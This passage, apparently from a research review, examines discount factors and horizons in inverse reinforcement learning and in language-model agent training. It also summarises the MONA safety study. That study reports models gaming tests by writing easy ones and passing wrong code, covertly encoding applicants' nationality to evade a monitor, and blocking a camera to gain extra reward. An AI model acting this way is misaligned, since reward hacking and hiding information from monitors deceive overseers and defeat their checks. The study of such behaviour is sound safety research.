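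A third basis is what the designers owe to people affected later. The economist Arthur Pigou attributed impatience to a failure of imagination, writing in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, objected on moral grounds in 1928 to discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later. The objection is strongest when one person decides and another suffers the consequences. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury today counts as much as about 130 equally bad injuries a century from now, though the people injured then would suffer just as much. Parfit's argument doesn't justify discounting here, because an injury to a stranger is no less serious for being weakly connected to the decision-maker's present self.

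Several economists have argued that without discounting, people who earn interest on their savings should postpone all consumption forever. Frederick and colleagues answer that this follows only for people who live forever and for whom an extra unit of consumption is worth almost as much when they are rich as when they are poor. Uncertainty is a better reason to give distant outcomes less weight, since a predicted harm may never happen. But a designer can account for uncertainty by multiplying the harm by its probability, without lowering γ.

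The case for having an AI copy people's own discounting is strongest for tasks like ordering a snack, where the person who chooses also bears the consequences, and weakest for decisions like where to store waste, whose harms fall on people who can't take part in the choice.

An AI system that serves several people faces another problem even if each of them is perfectly consistent. As Cohen and colleagues report, Jackson and Yariv proved that if people differ in patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences that doesn't let one person decide everything gives extra weight to the present. A small example shows the cause. Suppose one user has γ = 0.9 and another has γ = 0.5, and the system averages their discount weights:

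| Delay (steps) | Patient user | Impatient user | Average | Average as a share of the previous step's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

If an AI system averages the discount weights of a patient user and an impatient one, the average falls steeply at first and more slowly later, as a hyperbola does, because the impatient user's weight is soon close to zero. If the system recalculates the average at every step, it will plan to wait for some rewards and later decide not to. It could stay consistent by keeping the weight it first gave each date, but then its choices after the first few steps would depend almost entirely on the patient user's preferences.

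### Why behaviour leaves the discount factor open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour, without asking about their time preferences. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. One standard model assumes that people always choose the best action. Another assumes that they sometimes make mistakes, but are more likely to choose an action the more valuable it is. Both models require a value for the discount factor γ.

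The algorithm can't simply learn γ from the same behaviour. Suppose an observer watches a technician choose between the quick fix, with a reward of 6, and the lasting repair, whose reward comes five steps later. The choices depend only on what the repair is worth to the technician today. A value of 9.51 could come from a reward of 10 at γ = 0.99 or a reward of 16.1 at γ = 0.9, and watching more choices between the same two options wouldn't show which is correct.

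Economists call this an identification problem. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that, in standard economic models of decisions over time, data on choices can't determine the discount factor without further assumptions. A common assumption is that some circumstance changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate reward. The observer could separate the two explanations of the technician's choices by watching ten-step repairs, but only by assuming that a finished ten-step repair is as valuable as a finished five-step one.

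The money experiments rely on the same kind of assumption. Researchers calculate discounting by treating the amounts they set as the rewards. If people can save and borrow, as Cohen and colleagues stress, researchers don't know what a payment is worth to a participant on a given date, so the calculation isn't justified.

### How a tiny error in γ can produce a large error in the reward

An observer who has to guess γ can't be sure of inferring a reward close to the true one, even if the guess is close. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with a wrong γ, the standard models can't guarantee a reward function with the same best policies as the real one. They presumed that an almost correct γ would still lead to similar policies, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed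 that this isn't guaranteed either.

The proof uses potential-based shaping, which adds progress rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that never change the best policy. Shaping moves reward from one step to another and makes the later amount larger to compensate for discounting. The agent's choices stay the same, so an observer can't tell the old reward from the new one. But the compensation is exact only if the agent's discount factor equals the γ in the formula.

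Suppose a person can take a direct route for a reward of 5 now, or a detour that pays nothing on the first step and 10 on the second. The person's real discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 9 and the person usually takes it. An observer assumes γ = 0.91, and can tell from the person's occasional mistakes how much better the detour is. Both rewards in this table explain the behaviour perfectly under that assumption:

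| Reward on the detour | Value at γ = 0.91 (assumed) | Value at γ = 0.9 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 9.89 | 9 | 8.9 |
| −901, then 1,000 | 9 | −1 |

The first is nearly right. If the algorithm settles on the second, an AI system that then plans with the person's real discount factor takes the direct route, which the person likes less. The formula has moved about 1,000 units of reward between the steps, so the error of 0.01 in γ changes the detour's value by about 10. An error of 0.0001 would have the same effect if the formula moved 100,000 units, and the behaviour doesn't rule that out.

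Skalse and Abate measure the error by how differently two reward functions rank all possible policies. A distance of 0 means identical rankings, 1 means opposite rankings, and almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate prove the same for any error about how actions change the environment, and show that small inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors. In the models that allow for human mistakes, an observer who misjudges only how often the person makes them still gets the right ranking.

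This is a worst-case result, and it depends on extreme rewards being possible. If the observer in the example knew that every reward on the detour was between -20 and 20, the error in the detour's value could be at most 0.2, and it would still be the better option. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but only if the restricted set includes the person's true reward. Their earlier paper also gives an exception for tasks where only one step carries a reward, because γ then doesn't affect which policy is best.

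A wrong guess about human discounting can go unnoticed in a learned reward as long as the AI system only imitates the person. If the system also plans with γ = 0.91 and stays in the same environment, either reward makes it take the detour, as the person did. The error starts to matter when someone corrects γ or moves the system to a task with different delays.

### Inferring the preferences of inconsistent people

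People may not have a constant discount factor γ for the observer to infer. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a person considering joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

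People's behavior then depends on how well they know themselves. A naive person joins a gym and then never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees that they wouldn't exercise and doesn't join. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so an observer needs to know which kind of person is acting as well as how steeply that person discounts.

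The sophisticated person's choice not to join is especially uninformative, because somebody who gets nothing out of exercise wouldn't join either. Without discounting, the full plan is worth 13 to the sophisticated person but would be a mistake for the other. An assistant designed to help both of them follow their long-term interests couldn't tell from this choice which one to encourage.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in nearly every task that ends after a limited number of steps. Even if the observer has unlimited data on a person's behaviour and knows exactly how that person discounts, the behaviour fits different reward functions whose best policies differ under a constant γ. The only exceptions arise when the person's discounting over the first step matches that γ. Designers who want to replace people's actual discounting with the kind those people endorse on reflection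 therefore can't do so from behaviour alone. They would have to ask people or add assumptions about what people value.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built inconsistency into the model of human behaviour used to infer preferences. In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An algorithm that assumes consistent planning has trouble explaining the route, since a person who had wanted doughnuts from the start could have gone to a closer branch. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting can infer that the person preferred the café but gave in to temptation. How well this approach works depends on how accurately the algorithm models the person's inconsistency.

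A 2021 study by Chan and others, cited in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found in experiments that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. This makes the worst case look less typical, although the finding doesn't show how good a model has to be.

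Learning people's biases from data would spare researchers from specifying them by hand. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm that learns the biases and the reward together, and is designed to favor simple explanations, can arrive at absurd ones. It could conclude, for example, that someone who pursues a goal perfectly has the opposite goal and always makes the worst possible choice, since the behavior would be identical.

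### A test with the wrong human horizon

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested what happens when an algorithm assumes the wrong horizon for a person. Their robot infers what the person, Alice, cares about from the state in which she has left her surroundings, without ever seeing her act. If a fragile vase stands in the middle of a room that Alice has been crossing, she has probably taken care not to break it. To reason this way, the algorithm has to assume how many steps Alice has been acting and planning for.

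The robot did worse when it assumed too few steps. If Alice has taken only one or two actions in her life, almost any goal could explain them, so the robot learns little.

When the robot assumed too many steps, it still learned what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice wants it intact. But it was worse at inferring what Alice wanted done. In one environment she had picked two apples, and the robot was supposed to continue the harvest. An algorithm that assumed she had been working for 100 steps inferred that she didn't care much about apples, because she could have picked many more. In another, Alice had put a battery into a toy train that stops after ten steps without a new one. If she had been there for 100 steps, she must have left the train idle until the 98th, which few goals would explain.

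So overestimating Alice's horizon was the safer mistake for learning prohibitions, but not for learning tasks. At worst, a robot with a badly wrong horizon did only about as well as if it had followed its original instructions and ignored Alice. The experiment used small grid worlds whose workings the algorithm knew in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that underestimating the horizon could be more harmful in realistic settings, where people make long plans and an observer may see only part of one. They varied the number of steps in the horizon rather than a discount factor, so the experiment doesn't directly test the theorems about γ.

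## Training experiments with different discount factors and feedback horizons

People's behaviour gives designers only a rough idea of the horizon they should intend. The specified horizon is easier to study because researchers can train the same language model several times and change only the discount factor. The results so far conflict. A discount factor of 0.95 lowered task completion by up to 13.5 percentage points in one set of agents, while another agent did slightly better with it than with no discounting.

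### How a horizon enters language-model training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to treat this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The reward is typically zero until then, when the finished text earns a single score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, since the total reward can't be infinite in an episode of limited length.

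When each token counts as a time step, developers have little room to set γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would be worth about 0.00004 of its full value. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe two alternatives in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents. Developers can treat each whole response as one action, so that a step is one turn of a conversation or one use of a tool. Or they can treat the entire interaction as a single action, so that there are no later steps to discount. Many developers do the latter when they train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. The model attempts the same task several times, GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and every turn in an attempt receives the same credit.

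When γ is 1, only the end of the episode limits the horizon, so a fault that users discover a month after it ends does not affect the return.

### Discounting as a tax on length

If the only reward comes at the end, a discount factor has no early and late rewards to weigh against each other. It simply makes success worth less the more steps it takes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions by searching the web, in an average of 23 reasoning steps. If the agent answers correctly after T steps, step i receives

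r × γ^(T−i)

where r is the reward for a correct answer. The last step receives r in full and earlier steps receive less. With γ = 0.95, for illustration, the first step of a 10-step success receives 63% of r and the first step of a 20-step success 38%. Training therefore reinforces the opening moves of short searches more strongly.

Moonshot AI introduced the rule to make the agent efficient and applied it only to correct answers. Discounting penalties for wrong answers would have made the agent less efficient, because the early steps of a long failed attempt would be penalized less than those of a short one.

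Such a rule penalises length. At γ = 0.95, ten more turns reduce the value of success by 40%, so an agent that maximises discounted reward would use a method that takes ten turns longer only if it succeeded at least 1.67 times as often. If the short method works more than 60% of the time, no method that takes ten turns longer can beat it, even one that never fails. Moonshot AI's own results suggest that extra steps can be valuable. When the company gave the agent a way to manage its limited memory, the agent took 30% more steps, gathered more information and performed better.

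### Lower completion rates on AppWorld

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, measured the effect of the tax in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent carries out a request by calling tools over many turns. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with a limit of 50 turns, and tested them on 168 others. They trained each model three times at each setting.

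In one task from their paper, the agent is asked to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other two alarms. Automatic checks on the final state of the apps determine whether it succeeded. The ProCredit method also runs these checks after every turn and rewards the agent for increasing the share of checks passed. Each turn's credit has two parts. The first compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the same task and is never discounted. The second depends on the rewards from that turn onwards, and Ma and colleagues changed γ only in this second part.

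The table gives the share of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. It includes GiGPO, an earlier algorithm that Ma and colleagues trained on the same progress rewards.

| Model size (billion parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5% (0.5) | 68.5% (2.5) | 64.7% (5.1) | 64.5% (3.8) |
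| 9 | 78.2% (2.6) | 68.2% (5.7) | 75.3% (2.0) | 69.8% (2.2) |
| 35 | 78.7% (0.9) | 65.1% (7.4) | 74.4% (5.2) | 57.0% (3.3) |

The loss at the smallest size is close to the variation between runs, but the losses at the two larger sizes are well outside it. Discounting also made ProCredit less reliable, since results varied more across the three runs at every size.

GiGPO's default is γ = 0.95, which Ma and colleagues note its developers adopted without testing other values. At the largest size, this default lowered GiGPO's score by 17 points and left it far below plain GRPO, which completed 75.0% of tasks. A researcher who compared the two algorithms at their usual settings would have attributed the shortfall to GiGPO's way of assigning credit, but most of it came from the discount factor.

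Ma and colleagues also divided the test tasks by difficulty for the two smaller models. The last column shows the average number of turns divided by the success rate, a rough estimate of how many turns a company that can retry failures would need per completed task.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 → 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 → 0.95 | Turns per completed task, γ = 1 → 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 20 → 17 |
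| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 32 → 29 |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 167 → 164 |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% | 17 → 16 |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% | 27 → 28 |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% | 161 → 246 |

The discounted agents took fewer turns on tasks of every difficulty. Ma and colleagues conclude that the losses fall on medium and hard tasks, although the 9-billion-parameter model also lost almost 7 points on easy ones. This pattern is consistent with the effective horizon of 20 turns at γ = 0.95, since the undiscounted agents took more than 30 turns on hard tasks. The test measures only task completion, so by that standard γ = 0.95 sets a misspecified horizon. A company that pays for every turn might still prefer the shorter attempts, which cost slightly less per success for the 4-billion-parameter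 model. For the 9-billion-parameter model on hard tasks, however, discounting raised the cost per success by about 50%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the length tax. They prove that if a turn is added that changes nothing, the credit of every earlier turn falls by a fraction 1−γ of the discounted rewards still to come, which is 5% at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the agent wasted the turn or used it to look up something it needed. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases at γ = 0.95. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%.

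Rewarding short successes accounts for only part of the loss. In a further test, Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. The models, from smallest to largest, then completed 71.7%, 73.6% and 74.3% of tasks. Also discounting the groups that included failures lowered these figures by another 3, 5 and 9 percentage points.

Two features of the method may exaggerate the effect of the horizon itself. First, one part of the credit is never discounted, so the agent trains on two different objectives at γ = 0.95 but on a single one at γ = 1. Second, Ma and colleagues kept the same progress reward when they changed the discount factor. That reward is proportional to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the share of checks passed. The theorem about harmless progress rewards requires γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the same only at γ = 1.

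### Tasks where discounting helped

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the range each time and needs at most six guesses. Agents with lower discount factors took fewer turns and came closer to this six-guess limit. In one example, an agent at γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then correctly concluded that the number was 22. In another, an agent at γ = 0.999 used all ten of its guesses, including one repeat, without finding the number.

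Liu and colleagues attribute the failure at γ = 0.999 to the lack of an incentive to finish early. But that agent still had a strong incentive to finish, since a correct tenth guess was worth 99% as much as a correct first one. An agent that planned perfectly at γ = 0.999 would also have used binary search. Heavier discounting therefore seems to have helped the model learn a strategy that was already the best one, rather than correcting its goal. Liu and colleagues add that developers who use GRPO, which has no such discount, get efficient behaviour by adjusting the maximum number of turns.

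*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies a discount to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers a mathematics problem. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its correct attempts take L steps on average, then for γ close to 1 its expected discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the second factor approaches 1 for every policy, so any difference in accuracy outweighs differences in length, and length only decides between equally accurate policies. The paper uses this argument to reach its result on Blackwell optimality, and it holds only if γ is close enough to 1. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time in two steps, and another always succeeds but takes three steps 90% of the time and four steps otherwise. The reliable policy is better only if γ is above about 0.815.

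Each correct answer earned a reward of the discount factor γ raised to the number of reasoning tokens. The researchers did not discount the reward for correct formatting or the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 point, partly because the model left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also had to limit how fast the model could change, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

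| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH (competition problems) | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
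| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |

Responses became much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. The apparently large gain on AIME amounts to between one and two more correct answers, because the test has only 30 problems. More importantly, the researchers tried several discount factors and reported the one that gave the shortest responses without reducing accuracy in training. The results therefore show that each model had a harmless discount, but they don't establish that a discount chosen in advance would be harmless. In a separate test with a smaller model, stronger discounting did reduce accuracy.

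The discounts in that separate test were extremely small, with 1−γ between 0.0000001 and 0.0000005. At the upper end, the effective horizon is two million tokens, and saving 200 tokens raises the value of a correct answer by only 0.01%, which is too little to justify a noticeable loss of accuracy. Yet responses of a few hundred tokens still became shorter, probably because GRPO, in its standard form, divides differences in reward by their spread within a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt is correct, the only differences left are the tiny ones due to length, and the division magnifies them. When the training algorithm rescales rewards in this way, engineers can't determine the specified horizon from γ alone.

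In a third case, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, under a limit of 50 steps. Their method, described in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (CRBC), merges eight attempts at a task into a map of the situations they have in common. It then estimates the discounted probability of success from each situation and credits an action for raising that probability. The agent completed 95.6% of tasks at γ = 0.95, 96.1% at 0.98 and 95.3% at 0.99, but only 93.4% without discounting.

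The reason may lie in groups where all eight attempts succeed. Without discounting, the estimated probability of success in these groups is 1 in every situation, so no action can raise it and the method can't distinguish a direct route from a detour. With a discount, the direct route earns more. But the difference between the best and worst settings is only 2.7 points, or three to four of the 128 test episodes. The undiscounted figure also corresponds to 119.5 episodes, which can't be the average of three runs, so it is probably the average of two.

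Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, also report a benefit from discounting, for a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. Its average score was 46.9% at γ = 0.9 and 46.2% at γ = 1. But the figures for γ = 1 are identical to those of a version with neither discounting nor the method's partial rewards for wrong answers. Adding only discounting to that version lowered the score to 45.3%, so the improvement may come from the partial rewards. The model also had at most three turns, so a discount factor of 0.9 could make little difference.

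### Why the results disagree

An obvious explanation is that discounting does harm when the effective horizon is shorter than the task.

| Task | Effective horizon | Typical or maximum length | Effect of discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 10 turns | 6 guesses with binary search | Better strategy |
| Mathematical reasoning | 2 to 10 million tokens | A few hundred tokens | Shorter, with similar accuracy at the best setting |
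| ALFWorld | 20 to 100 steps | At most 50 steps | 2 to 3 points better |
| AppWorld | 20 turns | 16 to 34 turns | 3 to 13.5 points worse |

This explanation fits the results for number guessing and AppWorld, but ALFWorld is a problem for it. At γ = 0.95, agents in ALFWorld and AppWorld had the same effective horizon and the same 50-step limit, yet discounting helped the agents in one environment and harmed those in the other. The explanation could still be right if agents in ALFWorld usually finish well before the limit.

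The usefulness of the extra steps probably matters too. A discount penalizes useful and wasted steps alike, so it does the least harm where most of the extra steps are wasted. A repeated guess in the number game is a waste, and the mathematics models evidently wrote many tokens they didn't need. In AppWorld, an agent often has to look something up before it can act, and it may fail if it skips the lookup to save a turn.

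The algorithms also differ in what they compare, which could explain the contrast with ALFWorld. ProCredit's discounted term compares every turn of every attempt at a task with a single average. Suppose all the attempts succeed in 30 turns, leaving progress rewards aside. At γ = 0.95 the first turn has a return of 0.23, the last has a return of 1, and the average is 0.52. The first turn's return is below average, so training makes the agent less likely to repeat that turn, even though it began a successful attempt. At γ = 1 every turn has a return of 1, so this doesn't happen.

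CRBC compares an action only with other actions in the same situation, so in ALFWorld it compared opening moves with each other and not with the final ones. GiGPO does too, but in the AppWorld experiment it treated two turns as the same situation whenever the agent had passed the same checks. It therefore compared an early lookup with the later action that passed the next check, and discounting favoured the later one. In ALFWorld, where a situation includes the agent's location and what it is holding, GiGPO used the same γ of 0.95 and completed 89% of tasks, against 78% for GRPO. Training CRBC on AppWorld with and without a discount would test this explanation directly.

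The experiments also differ in model size. The harm in AppWorld grew with size, and the ALFWorld model was smaller than any of the three that Ma and colleagues used.

Ma and colleagues recommend γ = 1, but they tested no values between 0.95 and 1. Ren and colleagues got their best result at 0.98. In AppWorld, the first turn of a successful 34-turn attempt would keep 72% of the final reward at γ = 0.99, compared with 18% at 0.95. A milder discount might therefore have shortened attempts there with a much smaller loss.

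### When the feedback arrives

Developers also choose when to score an agent's work, and this choice can affect training even without discounting. Ma and colleagues compared ProCredit with a version of GRPO that added the same progress reward to the total for the whole attempt. ProCredit also credited progress to the turn where it happened. Both methods gave each attempt the same total score and used γ = 1, but ProCredit's task completion rate was higher by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Ma and colleagues prove that, for tasks that an agent can always solve, adding progress to the total leaves the best policies unchanged. The better timing therefore helped the models learn which turns had mattered, without correcting the reward or the horizon.

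A different problem arises if people score the work before its consequences appear. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this in chatbots that learn from human ratings. Before raters score a response, they see a simulation of what happens after the user follows the chatbot's advice. The paper tests this method in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Users benefited significantly more from the advice than they did with training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high.

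Whether this corrects the horizon or the reward depends on why the immediate ratings were wrong. The reviewer who scores the server agent after two steps favours the quick fix. If a simulation shows the reviewer the server at step five, the repair earns its 10. Only the horizon has changed, because the reviewer values a working server the same way both times. If the reviewer had instead been rating how confident the agent sounded, looking further ahead would help only by making the reviewer judge something else, which corrects the reward.

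*RLHS* probably does some of both. Users may like advice at first even when it serves them badly, and a rater who sees the outcome may apply the same standard with better information or switch from judging the conversation to judging the result. Researchers could separate the two by showing raters outcomes that follow immediately. If ratings were already accurate in such cases, the delay was the problem.

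Raising γ wouldn't have helped in either case, because the immediate ratings left out the later consequences. An engineer who checked the settings would find γ = 1 and no sign of a short horizon, so premature feedback is harder to detect than a low discount factor.

Simulations have a limited horizon, so a reviewer who sees five steps ahead would still mark down a repair that takes ten. A system could learn to postpone its faults until after the simulation ends. Errors in the simulation also become errors in the reward. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulated outcome may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes, and proposes simulations that adapt to the situation. Developers could instead ask raters to use their own foresight, as in MONA, a safety method that keeps later outcomes out of the reward.

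*CollabLLM* (2025) bases a reply's reward on the conversations likely to follow it. A simulator continues the conversation from each possible reply, and a scoring function rates the whole result against the user's goal. Suppose a user asks for a report without saying who will read it. Someone rating single replies might give an immediate draft 6 and a question about the readers 2. If the finished report would be worth 7 after the draft and 9 after the question, scoring the simulated conversations would rank the question higher.

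This corrects the horizon and changes little else, although it takes the form of a new reward. *CollabLLM* includes the value of later turns in the score for the current reply, much as the advantage reward does, so the model can still learn from one reply at a time. The scoring function is separate from the horizon, but developers who switch from rating replies to rating whole conversations may change both. They could isolate the effect of the horizon by keeping the scoring function fixed and varying how many turns they simulate.

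Like the advantage reward, the new reward depends on the conditions under which the developers calculated it. If the simulated user patiently answers every question but real users don't, the model will ask too many questions, whatever the value of γ.

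## Training experiments that shorten the horizon for safety

An agent trained with γ = 0 has no reason to set up a gain that arrives later, but it also can't learn from experience that an early step led to a later success. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), keep the short horizon and have an overseer approve steps that seem likely to help later. In three test environments, this method prevented cheating that ordinary training produced, though the agents earned less reward.

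The developers want to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the developers wouldn't want if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that increase the reward only when combined, such as weakening a check and later submitting work that the check would have rejected. The reward in these experiments is therefore faulty, and the developers deliberately shorten the specified horizon to limit the damage.

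### How MONA changes the training objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action aᵢ with the largest expected value of

r(sᵢ,aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁,aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂,aᵢ₊₂) + … up to the end of the episode

Under MONA it learns to choose the action with the largest

rᴵ(sᵢ,aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The formula includes no later rewards. In practice, developers record whole attempts at a task, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and apply a standard training algorithm.

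Suppose an overseer expects the server agent's lasting repair to give a reward of 10 in five steps. Under MONA, the overseer gives the agent an approval reward of 9.51 for starting the repair, which is its value at γ = 0.99. The quick fix gives an immediate reward of 6 and no approval, so the agent starts the repair. Now suppose the agent could also disable the fault alarm, which gives no immediate reward but a reward of 12 at the next step for a repair it never made. Ordinary training at γ = 0.99 reinforces this, because 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 is more than 9.51. Under MONA, the agent gets only whatever approval the overseer gives for disabling the alarm. It therefore has no incentive to do so if the overseer sees no benefit in disabling an alarm, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick.

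Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. They also prove that if the overseer's approval equals the future value under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Like the advantage reward in Knox and colleagues' proof, ideal approval includes future value in the immediate reward, so the agent doesn't need a long horizon.

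Real overseers fall short of that ideal, so the agent misses good strategies that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. It baffled top players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant.

### Results in three environments

Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

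In the programming environment, the model writes ten tests for a problem, then writes code to pass them. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem well. The reward for the code is mostly the share of the model's own tests that it passes. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and evaluated on 500 others, with ten runs per method. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, and after about 500 training steps it was submitting wrong code that passed them. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

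In the loan environment, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from its summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

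The MONA model reached roughly 0.4, and the ordinarily trained model scored higher. Both models almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, so it must have been passing the nationality to itself in a form the monitor didn't detect. The MONA model's performance hardly changed.

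The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. In a follow-up post, *MONA Three Month Later*, they suggest that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, so it found an indirect way to use it first.

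The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with longer episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. The agent receives a reward of 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, so tampering yields about twice the reward of the intended behaviour. The designers' true reward subtracts 1 for the second box, so tampering scores about zero.

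Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that does the task properly, then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step but learned to tamper by obstructing the camera at longer horizons. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without tampering, and that horizon could be longer when obstructing the camera took more steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't use this result to choose a horizon if they don't know how long a harmful plan takes. Those designers would have to err towards a short horizon.

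This experiment sets the horizon with a sliding window rather than a discount factor. Lengthening the window doesn't always bring more reward or more risk. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The camera environment also shows that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping agents from discovering the bad strategy. Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs from a neural network that always tampered, and MONA training replaced the tampering with the intended behaviour.

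Still, the researchers designed these environments to produce multi-step reward hacking. In early versions of the programming task, the model was so unlikely to cheat that ordinary training and MONA both led to safe behaviour. In a fourth environment, an auction with two bidders, the researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion over a series of auctions. It didn't, so that environment couldn't show any benefit from MONA. The language-model tasks also had only two steps, far fewer than an agent takes in ordinary office work.

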